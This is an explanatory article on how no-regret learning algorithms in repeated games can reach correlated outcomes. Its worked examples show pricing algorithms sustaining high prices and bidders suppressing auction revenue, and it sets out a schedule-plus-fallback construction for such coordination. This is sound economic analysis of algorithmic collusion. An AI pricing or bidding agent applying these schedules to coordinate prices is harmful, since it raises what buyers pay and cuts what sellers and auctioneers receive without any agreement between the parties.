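# Why learning algorithms with guarantees against any opponent can still coordinate with each other

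## What does it mean for an algorithm to do well against any opponent?

A learning algorithm for a repeated game chooses an action in each round based on what happened in earlier rounds. Sellers use such algorithms to set prices, and advertisers use them to bid for ad space. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items set their prices with software.

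No-regret algorithms are a family of learning procedures with a mathematical guarantee that, over a long run, the user earns on average almost as much as the best single action would have earned, whatever the other players do. The user doesn't need a theory of the opponents or even need to know how many there are. When several no-regret algorithms play each other, their actions can still end up closely matched, even though each player chooses separately. In a market, they can keep prices high.

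### Games, equilibrium and feedback

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs that depend on what everyone does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, yet a player always gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. In a repeated game, the same players play a game like this round after round.

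A player can choose an action outright or use a mixed strategy, which draws an action at random with chosen probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. In matching pennies, one player tries to guess whether the other will show heads or tails. The equilibrium is mixed, with both players choosing each side half the time, because an opponent could exploit any preference for one side.

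Nash equilibrium suits players who know the game and can reason about each other, but learning algorithms often run without information about the payoffs or the opponents. Nash equilibria can also be hard to compute. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the result that, under standard assumptions, no procedure finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every two-player game, so simple learning rules cannot be expected to do so either.

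How much a player learns after each round also matters. With full feedback, the player learns what every available action would have earned in that round. With bandit feedback (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits"), the player sees only the payoff of the action it took. Crippa, Gur and Light (2022), in *Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks*, study players who have only bandit feedback, so they observe neither the other players' actions nor how many other players there are.

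### External regret

Suppose a player has k actions and plays n rounds, with payoffs between 0 and h. Write uᵢ(a) for what action a would have earned in round i, given what the others did in that round, and aᵢ for the action the player really took. External regret per round is

R = (1/n) × [ max over a of Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) ].

The first sum is the total of the best fixed action in hindsight, and the second is the player's own total.

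Suppose a game has four rounds and two actions, A and B. Action A has a payoff of 1 in the first two rounds and 0 in the last two, and B does the reverse. A player who chose B, A, A, A got 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Choosing the same action in every round would have given 2, whichever action it was, so external regret per round is (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25. External regret compares the player with the best fixed action, not with the best sequence, A, A, B, B, which would have given 4. A player who chose that sequence would have a regret of −0.5 per round. Stricter measures include swap regret, which uses the best substitute for each action separately.

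A no-regret algorithm is one whose external regret per round goes to zero against every possible opponent as the number of rounds grows. Economists often call this property Hannan consistency. It is not obvious that any algorithm has it, but James Hannan, an American statistician, published a proof in 1957 that some do. David Blackwell reached a similar result by another route at about the same time. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, recount that few people noticed Hannan's result, perhaps because of his paper's cryptic style and notation, and that computer scientists rediscovered the idea in the 1990s.

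### Why the algorithm has to randomise

No deterministic rule does well against every opponent, including the obvious one of playing whichever action has the best record so far. An opponent who knows the rule can work out the algorithm's next action in advance, then give that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1. The algorithm then earns nothing. Among its k ≥ 2 actions, at least one is played in at most half of the n rounds, and that action would have earned 1 in each of the remaining rounds. The best fixed action therefore earns at least n/2 in total, so external regret is at least 1/2 per round however long the game lasts.

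Exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge, escapes this by turning past payoffs into probabilities. It goes as follows.

1. Give every action a weight of 1, and fix a small number ε, the learning rate.
2. In each round, draw an action at random with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, multiply each action's weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power u/h, where u is what that action earned or would have earned.

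On the four-round example, with a very large learning rate of ε = 1, a weight doubles each time its action pays 1:

| Round | Payoffs of A and B | Weights of A and B | Probability of A and B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |

The expected total is 1.7, compared with 2 for the best fixed action, so the expected regret is 0.075 per round. Round 3 shows the danger of a high learning rate, because two good results had raised the probability of A to 4/5 just when A stopped earning a reward.

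A hostile opponent can know all these probabilities but not which action the player will draw. When there are two actions, the worst it can do is reward only the less likely one. But each time it does so, that action's weight rises, so the two probabilities stay close to one half and the player gets about half the available payoff. The best fixed action also gets about half.

The general bound comes from following the sum of all the weights. In each round this sum grows by a factor of at most 1 + ε × (the algorithm's expected payoff)/h, so it can become large only if the algorithm itself has been earning. At the end the sum must be at least as large as the weight of the best action, which is (1 + ε) raised to the power OPT/h, where OPT is that action's total. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

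expected total ≥ (1 − ε) × OPT − (h/ε) × ln k.

There are two losses here. A high ε makes the algorithm jumpy, which costs at most εhn over the whole game, and a low ε makes it slow to find the good actions, which costs (h/ε) ln k. The two are equal at ε = √(ln k / n), and regret per round is then at most

2h × √(ln k / n).

With 15 actions, payoffs up to 1 and a million rounds, this bound comes to about 0.003 per round. After only a thousand rounds it is 0.10, so the guarantee is useful only over many rounds. The number of actions has little effect because the bound depends only on its logarithm. Because the algorithm draws its action at random again in every round, the bound holds even if the opponent chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far.

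Step 3 needs full feedback. With bandit feedback, the algorithm has to estimate the payoffs it did not see. It divides the payoff it did see by the probability of the action it took, and records zero for all the others. If an action with probability 1/5 has a payoff of 0.4, the algorithm records 2 when it takes that action and 0 when it doesn't. It takes the action in one round out of five on average, so the estimates average 0.4. The algorithm must also try every action now and then, because dividing by a very small probability would make some estimates enormous. This method is called Exp3, and Hartline gives its regret bound as 2.63h × √(k ln k / n), or about 0.017 for the same 15 actions and million rounds. That is about five times the bound with full feedback, but regret still goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

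### A floor for one player, with the others held fixed

In matching pennies, the opponent shows either heads or tails in at least half the rounds, so always guessing the more frequent side would win at least half of them. A no-regret guesser does about as well as that over a long game, so it wins at least about half the rounds against any opponent. More generally, a no-regret player in a two-player game earns in the long run at least what the best mixed strategy could secure against an opponent trying to minimize the player's payoff.

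This is a modest standard. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, point out that if the opponent alternates between heads and tails, the guarantee requires the guesser to win only half the time, though a very simple rule would win nearly every round.

The benchmark also replaces the player's actions with a fixed one while leaving the others' actions unchanged, although in reality the others might have responded. This matters more when the opponent is also a learner. Consider tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and afterwards copies the other player's last move. A player who always defects against it gets 0.2 in every round after the first and has no external regret, since nothing would have done better against a long record of defections. A player who always cooperates gets 0.6 in every round, three times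 as much, but has substantial external regret, because defecting against that same record of steady cooperation would have earned a higher payoff. That comparison assumes tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating, when in fact it would have started defecting one round later.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a payoff rule that isolates the problem. If a player's last two actions were the same, repeating that action pays 1/2 and switching pays 1. If they differed, any action pays 0. Each payoff of 1 is therefore followed by a 0, so no player can average more than 1/2 over a long run, and a player who never switches gets that average. Yet this player's external regret is 1/2 per round, because the benchmark holds the history fixed and counts the payoff of 1 from switching in every round, even though no player could collect all of those payoffs.

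Their alternative, policy regret, compares what the player earned with what a fixed action would have earned if the player had used it from the start, including the effect on the opponents' reactions. Arora and colleagues also prove that if both players use algorithms whose choices depend very little on any few recent rounds, such as exponential weights, then low external regret implies low policy regret, at least when the comparison reaches back a limited number of rounds. External regret's failure to account for opponents' reactions is a serious problem mainly against opponents who respond quickly, as tit-for-tat does.

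The guarantee sets a lower bound on one player's average payoff, but it does not directly restrict the joint distribution of play, meaning the share of rounds in which each combination of everyone's actions occurred. If every player uses a no-regret algorithm, the only requirement on that distribution is that no player would have gained by switching to one fixed action throughout, which makes it a coarse correlated equilibrium. This condition does not require the players' actions to be independent of each other.

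### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Most experiments on algorithmic pricing use one small market, which Calvano and colleagues made standard. Two sellers offer similar products, each of which costs 1 to make. In every round both set a price at the same moment, and buyers choose between the two products or buy nothing. With the usual settings, seller 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ are

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [ e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 ],

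and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Economists call this logit demand. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of not buying. The cheaper seller gets more of the customers but never all of them, so a small price cut wins a modest amount of business.

The competitive price is the one in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price is the one that maximises the two sellers' joint profit. Banerjee (2023) gives these as 1.4729 and 1.9250 in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*. The formula gives each seller a profit of about 0.22 per round at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. But if one seller stays at the monopoly price, the other does best by charging about 1.66, which earns it 0.41 and leaves the first with 0.20. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two actions. Calvano and colleagues let their algorithms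 choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

A seller who knew the demand formula and could see the rival's price would have full feedback, but sellers in experiments usually know less. For example, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) show each agent both prices and its own sales and profit, but not the formula, so the agent can only guess what another price would have earned.

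If both sellers run exponential weights with full feedback for a million rounds, the bound of 0.003 holds comfortably, because profits in this market stay below 1/2. The bound is small compared with the gap of about 0.11 between monopoly and competitive profit. It still rules out both sellers charging the monopoly price in every round, because a fixed price of 1.66 would have earned either of them about 0.07 more per round, more than twenty times the bound.

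The no-regret guarantee alone does not force prices down to 1.47. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove this for a version of the market in which buyers cannot walk away. For any price above the competitive one, however high, there are no-regret algorithms that keep both sellers at or above it when they play each other, and neither seller would have done better by charging a fixed price instead.

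A guarantee against the worst possible opponent only weakly constrains two players who both have it. This is surprising, because such protection would seem to leave them little room for anything but competition. The guarantee also doesn't explain how programs that choose separately and exchange no messages could arrive at a shared pattern of high prices.

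## How can algorithms that choose independently end up with correlated play?

Suppose two players each have two actions, A and B, and both play A in odd rounds and B in even rounds. After 1,000 rounds, they have played (A, A) 500 times and (B, B) 500 times, so the joint distribution of play puts 1/2 on each of these pairs and zero on (A, B) and (B, A). If they tossed separate coins instead, each would still play A about half the time, but the joint distribution would put about 1/4 on each of the four pairs.

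In this example, neither player sends a message or observes what the other does. Their play can become correlated just because both count rounds. Anything else that both can observe, such as the previous round's prices, would work equally well.

Play can be correlated over time even when each player randomises separately. Suppose both players play A with probability 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.1 in even rounds, each making a separate draw. Their actions are independent within any single round, but over many rounds (A, A) occurs (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of the time, (B, B) another 41%, and the two mismatches only 9% each. Learning algorithms likewise make independent draws given the history so far, but their probabilities depend on that shared history and so can rise and fall together.

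Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* that correlation between separate learners requires play that keeps cycling. If every player uses a no-regret algorithm and all their strategies settle down, they can only settle at a Nash equilibrium. Each player would then be drawing from fixed probabilities, so their choices would be independent, and a player who has no regret against independent opponents is making a best reply to them.

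Algorithms that choose independently can fall into a correlated cycle that nobody planned, because each responds to what the others play. *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, by Ligett and Piliouras, describes a game for three players in a ring, each of whom chooses heads or tails and does better by differing from the player before. A player gets 0 for matching that player, 1 for playing heads against tails, and M, which is at least 1, for playing tails against heads. In the only Nash equilibrium, all three players randomise and each earns M/(M + 1) on average. When the players use a continuous-time version of exponential weights, their play instead approaches a cycle of six combinations, in each of which exactly one player matches the player before. That player gradually switches, which creates a match for the next player, who then switches too. The players earn more in this cycle, where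 their payoffs add up to M + 1 in every combination, than in the Nash equilibrium, where they add up to 3M/(M + 1). With M = 5, the totals are 6 and 2.5.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

The joint distributions that no-regret players can produce together have a simple description. Write q(a) for the share of rounds in which the combination a occurs, uᵢ(a) for player i's payoff from it, and a₋ᵢ for what the other players do in it. Then q is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every fixed action b,

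Σ q(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ q(a) uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over all combinations a. The left side is the player's average payoff. The right side is what the player would have averaged by playing b throughout, with everyone else's actions left as they were.

The proof that no-regret play leads to this set is mostly bookkeeping. The order of the rounds doesn't matter, so any record of play can be summarized by the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. These shares form a joint distribution. Under it, the left side of the inequality is player i's average payoff, and the right side is the average payoff of the fixed action b. External regret per round is the largest amount, over all choices of b, by which the right side exceeds the left. So if every player's regret per round is at most r, every inequality holds to within r, and as r goes to zero the joint distribution approaches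 the set on which all the inequalities hold exactly.

Economists usually explain the definition with a mediator. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes one who draws a combination from q and privately recommends to each player their own part of it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would prefer to ignore the advice and commit beforehand to one fixed action. Correlated play does not need anyone to organise it, because the record of play already contains the correlation. The mediator in Hartline's proof only picks a past round at random and reads out what each player did in it.

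If players score 1 for matching and 0 for failing to match, the alternating players each score 1 in every round, while a fixed A or a fixed B would have averaged 1/2. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria of the single round. Any mixture of Nash equilibria is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the set of coarse correlated equilibria is often much larger. In the market with 15 prices, the definition restricts the shares of the 225 price combinations with only 30 inequalities, one for each seller and each fixed price.

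The converse also holds. For any coarse correlated equilibrium, some no-regret algorithms will produce it when they play each other, and Monnot and Piliouras, in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, describe the two notions as strongly equivalent. In the construction, each algorithm follows a schedule for as long as the others do. Finding one coarse correlated equilibrium with high prices is therefore enough to prove that no-regret sellers can keep prices high, but it does not show what any particular algorithm will do. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, stress that an arbitrary no-regret learner need not end up at a given equilibrium. In Nisan and Zerah's simulations of the standard market, multiplicative weights went to the competitive price.

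### Games that leave no room

In some games the inequalities allow only one outcome. Suppose a player has a strictly dominant action D, one that earns at least δ more than any other action whatever the others do. Each round in which the player chooses another action adds at least δ to the amount the player would have gained by always playing D, and rounds in which the player chooses D add nothing. External regret per round is therefore at least δ times the share of rounds in which the player chooses other actions. If δ is 0.1 and regret per round is 0.003, that share is at most 3%, and it goes to zero as regret per round does.

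Two no-regret players in a prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting in almost every round. Their actions then vary too little to be meaningfully correlated.

This is consistent with the well-known result, noted by Hartline, that two sellers in a repeated game can keep up a high price even when a low price is dominant in the single round. They can do so because strategies such as tit-for-tat make a price cut expensive later on. Those strategies work through retaliation, but external regret is calculated with the rival's actions held fixed. No-regret sellers can therefore hold prices high only through a pattern of play in which cutting to any fixed price would have lost money even if the rival had never reacted.

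Matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, also leaves no room for correlation. A no-regret player wins at least half the rounds, so if neither player has any regret, each wins exactly half. Each must also play heads and tails equally often, because otherwise the other player could have won more than half the rounds by always playing the same side. The only joint distribution that meets these conditions puts probability 1/4 on each of the four combinations.

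Pricing lies between these extremes. The sellers share an interest in high prices but compete for customers, and each seller's best price depends on what the other charges.

### A hundred rounds at 10 and one at 1,000

Nisan and Zerah prove their result about high prices in a simplified market with no production costs, where every buyer must buy from one of two sellers. With a price sensitivity of 1, a seller who charges p against a rival's price r gets a share 1/(1 + e^(p − r)) of the buyers and earns p times that share. The competitive price is 2, at which each seller earns 1 per round. There is no monopoly price, because buyers must buy no matter how high both prices are.

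Now suppose both sellers charge 10 in 100 rounds out of every 101, and 1,000 in the remaining round. Their prices are always equal, so they split the buyers evenly. Each earns 5 in every round at 10 and 500 in the round at 1,000, for a total of 1,000 over the cycle, or 9.90 per round, which is nearly ten times the competitive profit.

To see whether this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, hold one seller to the schedule and give the other a fixed price:

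| Fixed price | Profit in each round when the rival charges 10 | Profit in the round when the rival charges 1,000 | Average over 101 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 8.06 | 7.05 | 8.06 | 7.06 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 5.05 |
| 100 | about 0 | 100.00 | 0.99 |
| 993.1 | about 0 | 992.1 | 9.82 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 500.00 | 4.95 |
| Following the schedule | 5.00 | 500.00 | 9.90 |

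The best low price is about 8.06 and the best high price is about 993.1. Both earn less than the schedule, so each seller finishes with a regret of about −0.08 per round.

The example works because the hundred ordinary rounds and the one extraordinary round contribute equally to profit, 500 each. A seller who undercuts a rival by the right amount takes nearly all the buyers instead of half of them, but has to lower its price to do so, so its profit from that kind of round can almost double but not quite. Nisan and Zerah show that the best possible reply to any price r above 2 earns less than r − 1, while matching earns r/2. But one fixed price can profitably undercut only one of the two prices. At 993.1 the seller almost doubles its profit from the extraordinary round but sells practically nothing in the ordinary ones. At 8.06 it earns more in the ordinary rounds but loses nearly all of the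 500 from the extraordinary one. Either way, it gains less than half of the original total profit and loses about half.

How often the sellers charge each price matters. If both charged 10 in every round, each would earn 5 per round, but either could earn 7.05 by switching alone to a fixed price of about 8.05. If both charged 1,000 every other round, each would average 252.50, but either could earn about 496 by switching alone to a fixed 993.1. With prices of 10 and 1,000, the schedule leaves no regret if there are between 99 and 240 rounds at the lower price for each round at the higher one. For a different target price above 2, Nisan and Zerah replace 10 with the target and choose a second price far above it. They then divide the higher price by the target to get the number of rounds at the target price for each round at the higher one.

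If 1,000 is the highest price the market allows, 993.1 would earn the seller more in the expensive round whatever the rival charged, so a seller considering that round alone would have no reason to choose 1,000. External regret misses this gain because it compares the seller's earnings with those from charging 993.1 in all 101 rounds, which would have earned far less in the other 100. Swap regret counts the gain because it measures the effect of replacing 1,000 with 993.1 only in the rounds where the seller chose 1,000.

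This market is unrealistic because buyers have to buy, which lets one round be worth as much as a hundred others. In the standard market, where buyers can walk away, joint profit peaks at the monopoly price of 1.925, and the corresponding schedule is much less robust. Suppose the two sellers charge the monopoly price in one round out of ten and the competitive price of 1.4729 in the other nine. Each earns about 0.234 per round. A seller who charged a fixed price of 1.51 would have earned about 0.238, because that price is close enough to the competitive price to do well in the nine rounds and undercuts the monopoly price in the tenth. This doesn't rule out every other schedule in the standard market, but it suggests that a schedule's robustness depends a good deal on whether some compromise price does decently in every kind of round.

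### Quantities, prices and bids

Two older models of competition show how much a good compromise matters. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. In a Bertrand market, firms choose prices and the cheapest seller gets all the buyers. Uri Nadav and Georgios Piliouras found in 2010 that no-regret firms behave very differently in the two markets.

In the Cournot market, under natural assumptions, no-regret play brings the market to its Nash equilibrium. For two firms with no costs the reason takes only a few lines. Let the price be 3 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities that the firms produce. In the Nash equilibrium each produces 1 and the price is 1. Write q₁ = 1 + d₁ and q₂ = 1 + d₂, so that d₁ and d₂ are the departures from equilibrium. Firm 1's profit is

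(1 + d₁)(1 − d₁ − d₂) = 1 − d₂ − d₁² − d₁d₂,

and if it had always produced 1 it would have earned 1 − d₂. For firm 1 to have no regret, the average of d₁² + d₁d₂ must be zero or less. For firm 2 the same goes for d₂² + d₁d₂. Adding the two, the average of (d₁ + d₂)² must be zero or less, and since a square is never negative, d₁ + d₂ must be zero in essentially every round. Total output is then always 2 and the price is always 1. Some correlation can survive, since one firm may produce 1.1 whenever the other produces 0.9 and they may take turns, but buyers would never notice. The equilibrium quantity is such a good compromise that the firms cannot coordinate on anything that would raise the price.

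The Bertrand market behaves in the opposite way. In its Nash equilibria, two sellers with the same costs are enough to push the price down to cost and profits to zero, which economists call the Bertrand paradox because real firms seldom compete so fiercely. According to Ligett and Piliouras, Nadav and Piliouras found that no-regret sellers could still make significant profits, even when there are only two of them. That result was for demand that falls linearly with price. Maiti and colleagues extend it to any demand that does not increase with price, and to markets where prices move in small steps, such as cents. They prove that there is always a coarse correlated equilibrium in which each of two sellers with equal costs gets at least 1/(4e²) of the monopoly profit, or about 3.4%. This bound is cautious, since in the best equilibrium they computed for each of several common demand curves,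 each seller made roughly 1/e of the monopoly profit, or 37%, and the two together made about 74%.

The figure of 1/e is easiest to derive when costs are zero and every buyer will pay up to 1. Suppose the sellers always charge the same price as each other, but vary it from round to round so that it is at least y in a share 1/(ey) of the rounds, for every y between 1/e and 1. The price is then exactly 1 in a share 1/e of the rounds. A seller who switched to a fixed price y in that range would win all the buyers when the rival's price was higher and none when it was lower, so it would earn at most y × 1/(ey) = 1/e. The shared price averages 2/e, and the sellers split the revenue, so each also earns 1/e by not switching. The example with prices of 10 and 1,000 works the same way with only two prices. High prices are rare enough that the gain from undercutting them doesn't make up for the sales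 lost in the other rounds.

Bidders can keep an auctioneer's revenue low in the same way that these sellers keep prices high. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, study auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In every Nash equilibrium, the auctioneer receives at least the second-highest value that any bidder places on the item. If there are two bidders and both value it at 1, the price is therefore 1. But suppose the bidders always match each other's bids, bidding 1 minus the price in the Bertrand schedule, and each wins half the time. The auctioneer then receives 1 − 2/e on average, or 26% of the second-highest value, and neither bidder would have gained from any fixed bid. Feldman and colleagues also prove that no coarse correlated equilibrium gives the auctioneer a smaller share.

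When the bidders' values differ, the item can even go to the bidder who values it less. In another example from the paper, Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 2. In the table, "just above" and "just below" mean a very small difference.

| Share of rounds | Alice's bid | Bob's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | just above 0 | 0 | Alice |
| 2% | just above 0.1 | 0.1 | Alice |
| 3% | just below 0.5 | 0.5 | Bob |
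| 11% | just below 0.8 | 0.8 | Bob |
| 19% | just below 0.9 | 0.9 | Bob |
| 63% | just below 1 | 1 | Bob |

Alice averages 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.038. Her best fixed bid, just above 0.9, would win 37% of the rounds at a profit of 0.1 each, for an average of 0.037. Bob averages 1.016, while always bidding 1 would have given him 1. In a Nash equilibrium Bob would win every time and pay at least 1, so both bidders gain from the correlated pattern. The auctioneer receives less, about 0.91 on average. The outcome is also less efficient, because 4% of the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Feldman and colleagues show that the total value the auction creates is always at least 81% of the maximum if nobody bids more than the item is worth to them, and at least 63% if bidders sometimes do.

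These patterns all weaken quickly as more players join. With n sellers sharing the market equally, each gets only 1/n of the profit from following the schedule, while a seller who undercuts the rest still takes the whole market. Feldman and colleagues prove that n bidders with equal values can together keep at most a fraction n/e^(n−1) of the item's value. The same calculation applies to Bertrand sellers facing buyers who all pay up to the same price. The limit is 74% for two players, 41% for three, 20% for four and 9% for five. Maiti and colleagues prove that joint profit also falls exponentially with the number of sellers for other demand curves, and in their calculations it is negligible beyond five sellers.

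## How can an algorithm follow a joint schedule and stay safe against everyone else?

A program that charged 10 a hundred times in a row and then 1,000, whatever happened, would not be a no-regret algorithm. A rival who knew the pattern could charge 8.05 in the ordinary rounds and 993.1 in the expensive one. The program would then earn about 1.24 per round, while a fixed price of about 986 would have earned 9.75 against the same rival. To be safe, the program can follow the pattern only as long as the other seller does.

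Crippa and colleagues turn this idea into a construction that works for any coarse correlated equilibrium and any number of players. It has three parts.

1. **Schedule.** Choose a target distribution in which every share is a whole number of Kths. Write out a list of K combinations of actions, in which each combination appears as often as its share requires. Every player goes through the list in order, playing their own part of each combination, and starts again at the top when it runs out.
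2. **Test.** After each round, the player compares the payoff it received with the payoff it would have received if everyone had followed the list.
3. **Fallback.** At the first mismatch, the player throws away its records. From the next round on, it runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm, such as Exp3, and never returns to the schedule.

If all the players run this algorithm, they all start on the schedule, so no one sees a mismatch and no one ever leaves the schedule. After every K rounds, the joint distribution of play is exactly the target.

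A program that follows the 101-round pricing schedule only has to store the prices 10 and 1,000, the profits of 5 and 500 that go with them, and a count of the rounds. It doesn't need the demand formula or the rival's price.

### Why the combination has no regret

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and h, the game lasts T rounds, and any deviation by another player changes the payoff that the test checks. Then there are two cases.

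In the first case, no mismatch occurs, so play repeats the same cycle. Over each complete cycle, the player's average payoff equals its expected payoff under the target distribution, and any fixed action's average payoff equals what that action would earn against the target. The target is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so no fixed action does better. Only the last, unfinished cycle can produce regret, and it has at most K − 1 rounds, so total regret is at most (K − 1)h, however long the game lasts.

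In the second case, the first mismatch occurs in some round d. The best fixed action for the whole game cannot beat the best fixed action for each stretch of it, so it is enough to bound regret in each stretch and add up the results. Before round d everyone was on schedule, and the argument about complete cycles limits regret to (K − 1)h. Round d itself adds at most h. After that the fallback is in charge. If F(T) is the most regret that the fallback can accumulate over T rounds, then

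total regret ≤ (K − 1)h + h + F(T) = Kh + F(T).

The first term is fixed, and F(T)/T goes to zero because the fallback is a no-regret algorithm, so regret per round goes to zero.

The fallback's guarantee holds against every opponent, including one who remembers everything that happened before round d and plans around it. Crippa and colleagues originally fixed d and let the number of rounds grow. Their 2025 version, *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a single bound for each length of game that holds whenever the opponent deviates, even in the last few rounds.

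The proof uses the equilibrium condition whenever the players are on schedule, so the construction does not work for an arbitrary list. For example, two sellers who alternated between 10 and 1,000 would pass every test, but their regret per round would never shrink.

### Deviations that leave the payoff unchanged

A player with bandit feedback can miss a deviation, because two different actions by the opponent can produce the same payoff. This example shows only the player's payoffs:

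| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 1 | 1 |
| Player plays B | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the schedule is A against L in every round, and the opponent plays R instead. The player still receives 1 per round, as predicted, so it never switches to the fallback. But B would have earned 2 in every round, so the player's regret stays at 1 per round.

Crippa and colleagues deal with this at the start of their proof by changing the payoffs. They add to each of the player's payoffs an amount that depends only on what the others do, chosen so that the player can tell any two combinations of the others' actions apart. In the example, adding 3 whenever the opponent plays R turns the right-hand column into 4 and 5. B is still better than A by 1 against R, so the change affects neither regret nor the set of equilibria. Crippa and colleagues therefore assume, without loss of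 generality, that payoffs reveal every deviation.

The change is harmless for regret and equilibria, but it affects what the player knows. The real payoff is still 1. To work out that the adjusted payoff is 4, the player would have to know that the opponent had played R, which it cannot see. The 2025 version takes the same step. So the construction as it stands is safe in games where payoffs reveal deviations, or for players who can observe each other's actions, but not in every game with bandit feedback.

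This looks more like a gap in the construction than in the theorem. A player could occasionally try other actions at random, less often as the game goes on, and use the results to estimate what each action would have earned, as Exp3 does. It would leave the schedule once those estimates showed clear regret. The test would then measure regret whether or not the player could tell what the opponent was doing. The test would also have to tolerate the partner's occasional experiments.

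In the market with two sellers, a rival's deviation always changes a seller's profit, because at any given price that profit rises with the rival's price. With three sellers, one rival's price cut could offset another's increase and leave the seller's profit unchanged. Some hidden deviations are also harmless. If the winner of an auction bids more than the schedule required, a losing bidder still earns nothing, so it can't detect the deviation from its payoff. The deviation is harmless because the higher bid only makes the loser's alternatives worse.

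Monnot and Piliouras avoid the issue because their players see each other's actions and can compare them directly with the list. Their 2017 proof that no-regret play can reach every coarse correlated equilibrium also uses a repeating list and a fallback. Crippa and colleagues replace actions with payoffs in the test and extend the result to dynamic benchmarks, which are harder to satisfy.

### Random demand

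A more practical difficulty is that real sales fluctuate. A seller expecting a profit of exactly 5 would probably see a mismatch in the first round, and both sellers would abandon the schedule at once. Crippa and colleagues acknowledge that their construction depends on "perfect coordination" and leave noisy payoffs as an open problem.

Monnot and Piliouras also give a more tolerant test for players aiming for a mixed Nash equilibrium. Each player's actions are random, so the others can check only how often each action occurs. Play proceeds in blocks, and block n lasts n² rounds. A player fails the block if the frequency of any action differs from its equilibrium probability by at least n^(−α), for some fixed α between 0 and 1.

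With α = 1/2, for example, block 100 lasts 10,000 rounds and the tolerance is 0.1. An honest player with two actions fails block n with probability at most 2e^(−2n). These probabilities have a finite sum, so an honest player almost surely fails only finitely many blocks. A player who keeps using the wrong frequencies will fail infinitely many.

The response to a failure is also milder. Every player runs a no-regret algorithm for somewhat longer than the failed block lasted, which reduces the block's effect on average regret, and then returns to the equilibrium. A schedule for a market with random demand would probably need something similar, with tolerances that tighten over time and a way to return to the schedule after a false alarm.

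### Shares that no cycle can match

In a cycle of K rounds, each outcome's share of the rounds must be a multiple of 1/K. The 101-round schedule fits this exactly, but other equilibria do not. In the Bertrand schedule, both sellers charge the highest price in 1/e of the rounds, or about 0.36788. Because 1/e is irrational, a finite cycle can only approximate it. A 19-round cycle can use 7/19, or about 0.3684, and an 87-round cycle can use 32/87, or about 0.3678.

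The approximation must itself be a coarse correlated equilibrium, however close it is to the original schedule. In the Bertrand schedule, a fixed price just below the highest one earns exactly as much as following the schedule. If the sellers charged the highest price slightly too often, undercutting it would earn slightly more than following the schedule, and each seller would have a small regret that never went away.

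When all the payoffs in a finite game are rational numbers, such an approximation always exists. The set of coarse correlated equilibria then has flat sides and corners at rational points, so it contains rational distributions as close as one likes to any point in it. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* explicitly assumes rational payoffs. Because it relies on this approximation, the theorem guarantees a distribution within any chosen distance of the target, but not always the target itself.

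The limitation comes from using a fixed cycle. External regret doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, so the players could instead follow any agreed list whose frequencies converge to the target, such as one whose cycles grow longer and more accurate.

### The pricing schedule with a partner and with an undercutter

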